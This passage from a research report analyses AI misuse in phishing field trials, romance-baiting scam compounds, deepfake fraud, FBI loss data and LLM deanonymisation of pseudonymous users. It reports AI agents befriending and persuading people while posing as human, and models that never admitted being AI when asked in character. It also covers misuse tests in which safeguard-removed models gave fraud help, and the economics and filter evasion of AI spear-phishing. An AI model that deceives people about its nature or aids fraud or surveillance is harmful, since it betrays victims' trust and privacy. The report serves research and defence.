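The operator's advantage shrinks as models improve. If s rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the model's chance of finishing the 20 steps alone rises from 1% to 82%, so a supervisor can add at most 18 points. Agents are getting better at recovering from errors. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* noted in 2025 that newer models adapted to mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had tended to repeat them. OpenAI reports that its researchers' agents succeeded more often in July 2026 than in January, but people still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

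Greater reliability would replace only part of what the operator supplies. An agent that never made mistakes would still need a reason to do harm, and perhaps money and a way to avoid notice. Greater reliability also makes an agent more useful to criminals. Over four weeks in August and September 2026, the median number of agent actions per human prompt in the *Atria Dawn* project rose from 11 to 28.5, while people still made most of the final decisions. A fraudster with agents like these could run more schemes at once without giving up control of any of them.

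## Phishing: what field experiments measured

Whether phishing pays depends largely on what each email costs and how many recipients it deceives. Researchers can measure both by sending people harmless imitation phishing emails and counting how many click the link. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test of AI spear phishing so far, on the 7,741 employees of a German university.

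### One university, four kinds of email

The system started with only a person's email address. It searched the web for the address, then used language models to condense the results into a profile and write an email to suit it. The researchers reviewed the emails only to remove inappropriate ones, and they removed four.

All the models in this system were open-weight and had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They were small even when the team chose them, and they are far weaker than the best models of December 2026. The smaller ones often wrote badly structured emails that didn't fit the recipient, so the team fine-tuned the model that did the writing, training it further on examples of the task from a stronger model.

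The search found information about 4,010 of the employees, and 3,310 of these got an AI spear-phishing email. Another hundred, randomly chosen, got one written by a senior researcher with phishing expertise, who had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, either a password-reset message modelled on the university's earlier training exercises or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o, a 2024 frontier model that is now far behind the best models.

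| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing by an expert | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for the AI's spear phishing, which they calculate by dividing clicks by emails sent. For the other three types they divide by emails delivered, and calculating the AI's rate the same way would give 10.4%.

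They also conclude that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate, while BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing* (2026), a summary from the research institute behind the study, says it multiplies the rate by 2.4. Both figures are probably too high, because most of the generic emails went to people about whom the search had found nothing, and these people clicked less. Among people with public information, the generic emails got 32 clicks from 547 deliveries, or 5.9%, so personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. Compared with the AI's own generic email, which 6.8% of this group clicked on, personalisation multiplied the rate by only 1.5. If personalisation had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

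More information about a person didn't make the models' emails more effective. The click rate was 12.7% for the third of recipients with the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle third and 6.3% for the longest. The emails themselves are a likelier cause than greater wariness among people with a large public presence, because generic emails did equally well with the longest and shortest thirds (10 clicks from 183 deliveries in each). Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and drifted away from the facts about the person, which made the emails vaguer. The differences in wording were small, though, so this explanation is tentative.

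### The cost of a click

Preparing emails for all 4,010 people took about 50 hours on one graphics processor. Czybik and colleagues price this time at $100 and add $20 for web searches, for a total of $120, or three cents per email. Elsewhere they put the cost of reaching the 3,310 people who got AI spear phishing at $150, or 4.5 cents each. Their itemised costs support the lower figure.

Each of the expert's emails took seven minutes, which would cost $2.33 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. Since 24.2% of them worked, each click cost about $9.60. The model's emails cost three cents each and worked about 10% of the time, so each click cost about 30 cents. The model's emails worked less than half as often as the expert's, but its cost per click was about one-thirtieth as high. The expert would have to work for 62 cents an hour to match that cost. If the model's emails cost 4.5 cents each,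 its cost per click would still be about one-twentieth of the expert's.

An attacker with a short list of valuable targets might still prefer the expert. From 1,000 people, the expert would get 242 clicks for $2,333, and the model about 100 clicks for $30, so each of the expert's 142 extra clicks costs about $16. That is worth paying if the targets can authorise large payments, but not if they are ordinary customers of a bank. An attacker who has more addresses than any expert could write to has no reason to pay for the extra clicks.

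None of this includes the work of building the system. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, estimate that they spent 260 hours building a similar one, work that would cost $16,120 at the average pay of a machine learning engineer. An attacker who had to pay that much would get cheaper clicks from the expert until he had sent about 17,000 emails, more than twice the number of people in the German trial. The model would pay off sooner if he could buy the software or have a coding agent write it.

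### Why another trial found AI equal to experts

Heiding and colleagues tested their system on 101 volunteers, recruited mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities. GPT-4o gathered information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. Both are 2024 models that are now far behind newer ones. The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into four groups of about 25. In the control group, which got an adapted piece of ordinary spam, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails written by AI alone, and 56% for AI-written emails that people could correct before sending.

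Human correction added almost nothing here. The reviewers changed the text of 48% of the emails, but three quarters of these changes were minor, such as replacing a word or two. They spent an average of two minutes and 41 seconds per email, and their changes led to less than one extra person clicking. The AI's research was also mostly sound. It found the right person and enough information in 88% of cases, and the wrong person in 4%.

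The experts in the two trials did different jobs, so this result does not necessarily contradict the German trial, where the expert got more than twice as many clicks as the AI. Heiding and colleagues wrote a single email about a research project that was broad enough to interest students of almost any subject, and sent it to their whole group. Czybik's expert wrote a new email for each person. The smaller trial therefore compared individually tailored AI emails with a good human template, while in the German trial both the AI's and the expert's emails were tailored.

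Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also much more capable than a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters, and when Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it wrote better profiles than their local models had. An earlier experiment they cite, with 112 participants, also suggests that capability matters. GPT-4's emails reached a click rate of at most 44%, while human experts' emails reached 79%.

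A formatting mistake makes the experts' 54% harder to interpret. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link extended to the end of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. If the mistake drew attention to the link, the AI may have beaten the experts' template rather than matched it. The groups were too small to settle this. With 13 clicks from 24 people, the experts' true rate could be from about 35% to 72%.

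Click rates in this trial were also much higher overall, which the choice of writer can't explain. The volunteers had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and had told the researchers what they studied and where. The university employees had not volunteered, and they knew that imitation phishing was coming. The 54% is therefore weak evidence of how often AI would deceive a stranger. Neither trial tested a frontier model against an expert who tailored every message, so it is still unclear how they would compare.

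### How much the writing matters

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, compared phishing emails written by GPT-4, the leading model of 2023 but now far behind, with those written by a communications professional. They sent the emails to 9,129 employees of an American university and made them appear to come from inside the organisation. GPT-4's emails got clicks from 12.2% of recipients and the professional's from 10.9%.

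The supposed sender mattered far more than who wrote the email. About 21.5% of people clicked when the email seemed to come from their supervisor, whether a person or the model had written it. Only 4.7% clicked on a job offer from a colleague they didn't know. A university-wide message about a solar eclipse got 8.4%, and was the only one where GPT-4 got significantly more clicks than the professional. The supervisor and job-offer emails differed in topic as well as sender, but it seems that once an email is competently written, a plausible pretext helps an attacker more than better prose does.

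*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a thesis from Utrecht University, reports a phishing exercise at a professional services firm. The exercise used GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and found no significant difference between them. Emails tailored to the organisation persuaded more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual did.

One reason may be that some personal details can make an email less believable. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written using four levels of information about them. The lowest level included only their workplace, and the highest added their name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. Each additional level raised the average convincingness rating by only 2.4 points out of 100, but it raised the odds that people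 would say they'd click by 28%. Details that fitted someone's routine made an email more credible, while wrong or vague ones made people suspicious. The participants knew that the emails were fake, so the study measured opinions and not behaviour. Researchers often settle for this because deceiving people raises ethical problems. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, for instance, asked readers how suspicious they found AI-written emails and did not count clicks.

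Mistakes also drew attention in a small field trial from Milan. Maroni (2026, *Artificial Scams*) sent 28 students emails from a fully automated system, and eight clicked. Another 27 students received a generic email, and one clicked. The comparison is weak because the first group had volunteered through a form and the second came from a list the university supplied. In their replies, one recipient pointed out that the email had the wrong name, another that it had the wrong interest, and a third recognised it as phishing. A real attacker might have lost more than those three targets if any of them had alerted the university.

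### Older volunteers

Older people are a common target for fraud. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. Each person received between one and three emails, so the rate per email was 4.5%, close to the rate for the generic emails at the German university. These emails were also generic, written from templates that promised things like free coffee at a charity event.

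Chatbots from Meta, xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI wrote the emails, using 2025 models that are weaker than the current frontier. Twelve emails got clicks, including eight of the 91 from Meta's chatbot but none of the 33 from OpenAI's or the 40 from DeepSeek's. Because there were so few clicks and the templates differed between models, these results don't show which model deceives best. The trial also had no group that received human-written emails and no group of younger recipients, so it can't show that AI made the emails more effective or that age made people more vulnerable. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

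The researchers interviewed some of the people who had clicked. One, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

### From a click to a loss

In the study by Bethany and colleagues, 463 of the 1,052 people who clicked went on to enter information on the imitation website. The share varied with the pretext. Half of those who clicked on the supervisor's email entered something, but fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer did. Click rates alone therefore understate the advantage of a good pretext.

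Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often criminals turn this information into money, so they borrowed figures from marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. They multiplied these rates by an industry estimate of $136 for each successful attack. On these assumptions, a click is worth about $3.20 at the median, with a range from 80 cents to $11.

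If a click is worth $3.20, the expert in the German trial loses over $6 on each one, while the model makes almost $3. Even at 80 cents per click, the model comfortably covers its running costs. The expert makes a profit only near the top of the range. That may be realistic, because Bethany and colleagues cite research on real phishing websites in which at least 7.42% of visitors gave up their login details and later suffered fraud. At that rate, the expert would make about 50 cents per click and the model almost $10. The $136 payoff is a rough average from security companies, and these figures leave out the cost of moving the stolen money, which would threaten the expert's small profit first.

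### Filters, warnings and safer logins

At both large universities, the researchers arranged for their emails to bypass the spam filter, which a criminal can't do. This could have inflated the click rates, but when Czybik and colleagues exposed their emails to the university's commercial filter, it flagged one of 3,949. Heiding and colleagues had no special arrangement with email providers, and filters blocked none of their AI emails, though they blocked some of the ordinary spam the team tried out for the control group.

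These results are worrying because filters normally stop most phishing. Over 60 days, the defences at Bethany's university caught 18,693 phishing attempts and missed 934, or roughly one in twenty. If AI emails could get past filters that stop 95% of ordinary phishing, this would help attackers far more than a click rate 1.8 times higher. But filters check more than the text. Czybik and colleagues point out that the sender names in their own campaign would have exposed it once somebody noticed the pattern, and a larger campaign would leave more such traces.

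Defenders can also have a language model read the emails. Heiding and colleagues gave two models 363 phishing emails of various kinds and 18 legitimate ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of the phishing without a false alarm. GPT-4o did much worse, catching only 15% of the AI-written emails that the team had sent to its volunteers. Claude's true false alarm rate could still be as high as 15%, because the test included so few legitimate emails. Bethany's university delivered 30 million emails in 90 days, so a false alarm rate of just 1% would mean 300,000 wrongly flagged messages. Screening all 30 million would cost between about $100,000 and $270,000, at the $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails that Heiding and colleagues estimate for models from 2025.

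Warnings probably lowered the click rate in the German trial. Employees got training material a week before the first phishing emails, with instructions to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people who got no warning clicked more, so they regard their own figures as a lower bound. Routine training seems to have less effect than a fresh warning. IEEE Transmitter (2025) reports research in which employees with regular anti-phishing training did only about 1.7% better than those without it.

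Since some people will always click, Czybik and colleagues focus mainly on limiting the harm after a click. They recommend multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, so that a stolen password alone doesn't open the account. Passkeys give stronger protection. They are digital keys stored on the user's device that work only with the genuine website, so a fake login page has no password to steal. Passkeys should make most password phishing useless however well a model writes, but they can't protect someone who pays a false invoice or gets into a conversation with the sender. None of these trials measured how many clicks would still have led to a break-in at an organisation that used passkeys.

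## Scams: replacing labour, not expertise

A passkey can't protect someone who chooses to send money to a stranger she has come to trust. Winning that trust takes weeks of messages, so a language model could save a gang far more labour on a romance-baiting scam than on a phishing email. To find out whether gangs were using models this way, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them victims of trafficking, and 30 held more senior roles, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

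### Who does the work

The gangs split each scam into three stages. Workers first message large numbers of strangers to find out who has money and seems receptive. They then befriend the most promising ones for weeks or months. Once a victim trusts them, they hand the case to senior staff, who steer the victim into a fake investment. The estimate that 87% of the labour goes into conversation comes from a headcount of one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, and includes everyone who worked on the first two stages. Other gangs may divide the work differently, and a headcount doesn't show how much of the work software could do.

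Software could plausibly do much of the work in these scams, because the workers need little skill. They get training, scripts and a ready-made character to play, and one trafficking victim recalled that they "just had to copy and paste". They also drop people who have little money or keep raising doubts, which fits Herley's argument about viable targets.

All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies to victims. A few gangs were trying out systems that let one worker keep up several conversations at once, but no insider described a scam in which AI ran the whole friendship stage. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying an AI company for access to its models.

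The argument from cheap labour is weaker for gangs that hold their workers captive, because they already pay them very little. Replacing those workers would hardly lower c, the cost of an attempt. AI translation still helps by letting a worker who knows only Chinese write to people in Arabic or Spanish, which raises N, the number of people a gang can approach. Here AI does replace a kind of expertise, though gangs could already hire translators.

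Gressel and colleagues expect automation to spread as models become cheaper and police raids make the compounds riskier to run. They think people will keep control of the last stage because it is short, so automating it would save little labour, and because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

### A week of messages

To test whether AI could handle the friendship stage, Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers, mostly from a university community, to text two strangers for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Twenty-two volunteers finished. The volunteers believed both strangers were human, but one was an AI agent and the other was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a frontier model of early 2025, wrote most of the agent's messages, and the older GPT-4o summarised the conversations. Both models are now far behind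 the best ones.

In questionnaires at the end of the week, the volunteers reported more trust in the AI than in the human (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if people trusted both equally). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. On the last day, each partner also asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four).

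The second result is weaker than the first. If the two partners were equally persuasive, a gap of ten against four would still occur between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many people installed both apps. Some people may also have preferred one app to the other, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle game. Installing a free app is also a small request, and someone who does it for a friendly stranger might still refuse to invest their savings with him.

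The human partners weren't professional scammers. They lacked months of practice, and nobody was threatening them with violence if they missed a quota. The trial therefore suggests that a 2025 model can outdo a beginner at making friends by text, but it doesn't show that the model can outdo an experienced criminal. The volunteers had also agreed to keep talking, so the trial left out an early obstacle that real scammers face, which is that most strangers stop replying.

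The AI's advantage may have come from attentiveness more than cunning. Volunteers sent it at least 70% of their messages, and one described it as a very good listener. Software can give that much attention to each of dozens of victims, which a single worker can't do.

The agent made some bad mistakes, such as forgetting one person's name and sometimes introducing itself a second time, but volunteers accepted a simple excuse. A clumsy reply may therefore do less damage in a friendship than in customer service, which makes befriending people better suited to a modestly competent model. A few volunteers suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them persuaded themselves otherwise. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Perhaps the volunteers had already noticed the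 oddities but had no reason to act on them. A scam victim would be in the same position, but nobody would tell her that one of her contacts was an AI.

Safeguards did little to prevent any of this. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, another 2025 model, whether they were AI while the models were playing a human character. None disclosed it in 300 attempts. The team also ran 250 invented week-long romance-baiting conversations through three standard content filters. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, Meta's 2.0% and Google's 1.6%, but always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking friendly teasing for harassment. The researchers therefore put the detection rate at zero. Meta's filter caught 97.6% of conversations in which a scammer demanded unpaid tax, so it could detect open threats, but the messages in a romance-baiting scam contain no such threats before the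 request for money. A filter would have to track the relationship over several days and pick up changes such as a new friend starting to talk about investments.

### What models tell a would-be fraudster

A much larger test, by the UK's AI Security Institute, seems to point the other way. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) reports how much useful help language models give someone planning a romance scam, an identity theft or the impersonation of a chief executive. With advice from police and policy experts, the researchers wrote sequences of 12 questions that followed each crime from planning to expansion. In some versions the questioner admitted the criminal purpose, and in others the questions sounded innocent. The researchers tested 14 models in a total of 20,088 evaluations. The strongest models, such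 as Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were near the frontier in 2025, and all 14 are behind it now.

GPT-4.1 graded the answers from one to six for how readily a criminal could use them. A one was a refusal, a two was generic information, a three was a tailored draft that needed more work, and a four was material ready for use. Of all the answers, 88.5% scored one or two, and 5.6% scored four or more. Among answers from two models whose safeguards had been removed, 22.5% scored four or more.

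These two models weren't especially capable. The one with the highest predicted score was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model from 2024 that can run on a laptop. When the questions sounded innocent, it averaged 3.26, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.45, the lowest of all. Mai and colleagues found no clear tendency for larger or newer models to give more help. Scores on this test depended mostly on whether a model would answer at all, so a fraudster who found the best models unhelpful could do better with a much weaker one. However, the researchers didn't test that Llama model with its safeguards in place, so it isn't certain how much of its score came from removing them.

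The low overall score partly reflects the choice of models. Several Anthropic models, run at different levels of reasoning, made up more than half of the configurations that Mai and colleagues tested. A criminal would try several models and keep the one that helped, rather than choose one at random.

Some of the grades are also debatable. A model without safeguards, asked for life stories to put on fake dating profiles, gave an answer that scored four even though it included advice to be "authentic and honest" and not to make up a persona. The team also graded whether answers went beyond what a web search would provide, but experts judged this from experience, and nobody measured what a person could find with a search engine in the same time.

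### Two kinds of help

The two studies are compatible, because Mai and colleagues mainly measured the information a model gives criminals, while Gressel and colleagues measured the labour it does for them. A newcomer who asks a chatbot how to set up a romance scam needs knowledge, and a well-guarded model will probably refuse or tell him little that he couldn't find online. But a worker in a scam compound might paste in a message from a lonely widower and ask for a warm reply in Portuguese. The gang already has the plan, the fake website and the bank accounts, so the worker needs only the reply, and the request looks much like those of millions of honest users.

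The studies overlap a little. Some of Mai's questions were about engaging with victims, and about 6% of answers scored exactly three, the score for a draft that needs more work. Such a draft would be of little use to a system acting alone but could save time for a scammer willing to edit it.

If this explanation is right, AI should help established gangs more than beginners, and they should use it mostly for routine work. OpenAI's published cases fit this prediction. OpenAI reports in *Scam operations* (2025) that the scam operations it had banned that year mainly used AI to save effort within existing schemes, and that most of the scammers' requests were for simple tasks such as translation.

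OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two scams that very likely came from Cambodia. The company doesn't say which models the scammers used, but they were older than GPT-6.2 Astra. The first scam, which OpenAI calls "Date Bait", targeted Indonesian men with advertisements for a fake dating service. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist replied to the men who clicked and sent them to a messaging app, where human workers and automated replies kept the conversation going. A "mentor" then pressed them to make ever larger payments, using ChatGPT to write and translate the messages. AI therefore did most of the work at the start, and people took over as the payments grew, much as Gressel's insiders described. ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and their Indonesian-speaking staff.

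In the second case, "False Witness", the scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. They also set up a website that imitated the FBI's complaint centre. They used ChatGPT to forge documents such as a bar association membership card, but they most often asked it to translate.

It is hard to tell how much either scam made. Messages from the Date Bait gang suggested it dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. The company thought targeted advertising had done much to attract the victims. That may be true, but OpenAI has an interest in playing down its models' part in a crime. It also sees only its own customers, so a gang that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in these reports.

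In October 2025 OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. This is encouraging, but the estimate compares numbers of uses, not amounts of money. Someone who checks a suspicious text message protects one household, while a scammer may send one translated script to hundreds of people.

So far, AI seems to supplement forced labour more than it replaces it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to write to victims and to manage its workers. Staff kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and made advertisements for "chatter" jobs with flights and meals included. Some conversations mentioned escape attempts. In this case, AI may have made it easier to run a compound of captive workers.

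### Borrowed faces and voices

Deepfakes, which are synthetic video or audio of real people, are a partial exception to the pattern of AI replacing labour. A gang can hire more people to write messages, but hiring more people won't reproduce the face and voice of a particular company's finance director.

The best-known case involves Arup, a British design and engineering firm. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a secret transaction. According to Fortune (2024), he was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call on which deepfakes impersonated the financial officer and other colleagues. He then sent the fraudsters HK$200 million, about $25.6 million. The South China Morning Post reports that he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. Hong Kong Free Press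 (2024) reported that the police heard about the fraud on 29 January, after all the money had gone.

The software behind this was no newer than January 2024, and its deepfakes only had to look right for the length of a call. The fraudsters chose the target, invented the secret deal and arranged the bank accounts. Arup said that nobody had broken into its systems. The man they fooled had already partly recognised the scam, so the deepfakes overcame the sort of caution that anti-phishing training tries to teach. A call to the financial officer on a number the firm already had would probably have stopped the fraud, however good the video was.

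Romance-baiting gangs use the same technology more simply. Most of the 34 insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers swapped faces on short video calls to convince doubtful victims that they were seeing the person in the photographs. Here deepfakes do replace labour, because gangs had also used human stand-ins for such calls.

A more recent case may turn out to be larger. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that American prosecutors charged three people in November 2026 over a scheme that used fake voices and video of executives and lawyers. No court has yet tested these allegations.

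### What the FBI counted

The alleged takings in that one case are more than four times the $30 million that American businesses reported losing to AI-related business email compromise in all of 2025. This may be because the scheme ran for several years, or because companies report only a small part of such fraud. If companies do underreport, all the official figures may be too low.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. It recorded 22,364 of them, with an average loss of about $40,000. This was almost twice the average for all complaints, mainly because investment fraud made up so much of the money lost.

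| Type of fraud | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonating officials | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
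| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The romance row includes "distress" scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these scams. The shares for individual types could be somewhat higher than the table shows, because the FBI's full breakdown of AI-related complaints by type adds up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million.

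A complaint counts as AI-related if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. This works much like a keyword search of what victims wrote, so it misses AI they didn't notice. It can also overcount, because someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" fund would probably mention AI even if the scammers had never used any.

The FBI thinks many victims don't realise how much AI was involved, and notes that AI-related investment losses are only a small part of all investment losses. But that share would also be small if most of the scammers had not used AI, so the interviews are better evidence of an undercount. The FBI puts losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud at $7.2 billion and says gangs in Southeast Asia run most of it using trafficked workers. If all the scammers behind those losses used ChatGPT as routinely as the 34 insiders did, AI had some part in about a third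 of all the losses reported to the FBI, or eight times the official share. The 34 were not a random sample, so this shows only how large the undercount might be.

Even a perfect count of AI use wouldn't measure marginal uplift, since many of these frauds might have worked without AI. Researchers would need to compare similar scammers' earnings with and without AI, for instance by using a gang's accounts from before and after it adopted AI.

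One pattern in the FBI's figures is consistent with AI having given scammers some help. Complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025 but losses rose by only 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%. If AI had made conversations with victims cheaper, gangs could profitably pursue people with less money, which would lower the average loss. The average would also fall if more people reported small losses, or if warnings reached victims before they had lost everything. The FBI has been warning victims since 2024, and estimates that this has saved people more than $500 million.

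## Surveillance: when reading everything becomes cheap

Governments that spy on large numbers of people need workers to read what they collect, much as scam gangs need workers to write messages. Cameras, phone taps and social media can produce more material than any staff could get through. Somebody had to read the posts, listen to the calls and notice when two records concerned the same person, so officials had to save most of this effort for people they already suspected.

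Suppose a million people each write 20 messages a day, and an officer can read 500 an hour. Reading one day's messages would take 40,000 hours, or 5,000 officers working eight hours each. If a language model reads the messages first and passes on one in 10,000, one officer can read the remaining 2,000 in four hours. The model only has to sort and summarise; it doesn't have to plan an investigation or understand the politics very well. Even if it misses half of the messages the officer would have wanted, he will see far more of them than he would by spending the day reading 4,000 messages at random.

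Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that Chinese police seem to have checked people's phones by hand after the protests of late 2022 against Covid restrictions. In Urumqi, the capital of the Xinjiang region, an app had already automated this work. A leaked police database shows that it made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones over nine months in 2017 and 2018. The app, which had no language model, could recognise only exact copies of the roughly 50,000 files on a police list. A language model can also judge, rightly or wrongly, texts that are not on any list.

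### Finding the person behind an account

Connecting records can take even more labour than reading them. Deanonymisation, for example, means linking a pseudonymous account to a real person or to that person's other accounts. Researchers have long known that a few details can identify somebody, but using those details took either structured data, such as film ratings, or hours of a skilled investigator's time. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could deanonymise people from ordinary posts.

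The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for someone who fitted the summary. It named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong person in 25, and in nearly all the others it gave no answer. Its recall, the share of all targets it found, was therefore 67%, and its precision, the share of its identifications that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6.

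The agent did less well on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 people who posted about academic work, at 72% precision, and 9 of 36 who had asked for comments on their CVs, at 90% precision. Many people in the second group wrote about software engineering in terms that could have fitted thousands of others.

Real pseudonymous accounts would be even harder to identify because, as Lermen and colleagues point out, people who link to their LinkedIn pages may never have cared about anonymity. They expect recall to be lower in practice but see no reason why a careful attacker would make more wrong guesses. Even if they are right, precision would fall. If the agent had found only 34 of the 338 people and still named 25 wrong ones, over 40% of its identifications would have been false.

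The most realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists. It proposed names for 11, and nine of those names seemed correct. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so the figure is uncertain.

In a larger and more controlled test, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each owner's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The system extracted identifying details from people's posts, searched for the most similar candidates, reasoned about which one fitted best, and used a confidence score to decide whether to answer. The table shows how many owners it found when 90% or 99% of its answers had to be right.

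| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search without the reasoning stage | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and brief reasoning | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search and long reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The rise from 0.1% to 45.1% partly reflects a weak baseline. The older method comes from research on Netflix ratings and needs structured data, which forum posts don't provide. A skilled investigator would have been a tougher comparison, but nobody tested one on the same profiles.

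Lermen and colleagues don't think the models outdo a skilled investigator, who would recognise the same clues, but the models cost less to use. Until now, most pseudonymous users have been safe because finding them took more effort than it was worth. At $4 per person, having an agent investigate 10,000 critics would cost an official $40,000.

People who write more are easier to find. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films, the system tried to match two sets of each person's posts using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

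Safeguards may not help much, because this kind of surveillance consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which millions of people ask models to do for innocent reasons. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can detect this misuse. They suggest that websites could instead limit how much user data anyone can download.

### Would a weaker model do?

These tests used highly capable models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were frontier models in late 2025 and are now behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Nobody ran the whole attack with a small model or an open-weight one. However, Bengio estimated that open-weight models lag the leading closed ones by less than a year. If that is still true, an open-weight model as good as GPT-5.2 should be available by now.

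Judging by these results, a weaker model would probably identify fewer people or misidentify more, but it isn't clear how many. When the system matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, longer reasoning helped only if almost every answer had to be right. In the film test it helped at every level of precision, and at 90% precision it raised recall from 5.2% to 8.5%. The researchers also used GPT-5-mini, which is smaller and cheaper than GPT-5.2, to rank possible matches, with mixed results. It raised recall considerably in a test that matched people's older Reddit comments with their newer ones, but in the film test its rankings found only 0.7% of people at 99% precision, compared with 3.1% for GPT-5.2's own confidence scores.

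Sorting posts by subject is easier than working out who wrote them, and at least one group seems to have thought a small model was good enough for the task. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a set of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. Llama 3.1 8B appeared in the tool's code more often than any other model. This small 2024 model is now very far behind the frontier, and it hardly improved in *HAS-Bench* even with a partner's help.

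According to the group's sales material, the tool searched posts on sites such as X, Facebook and Reddit for calls to join protests about human rights in China, and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. The group also claimed its reports had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI couldn't verify any of these claims and didn't know whether anyone had run the code. The case is therefore evidence of what the developers chose, but not of how well the tool worked.

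### What officials asked for and what they have

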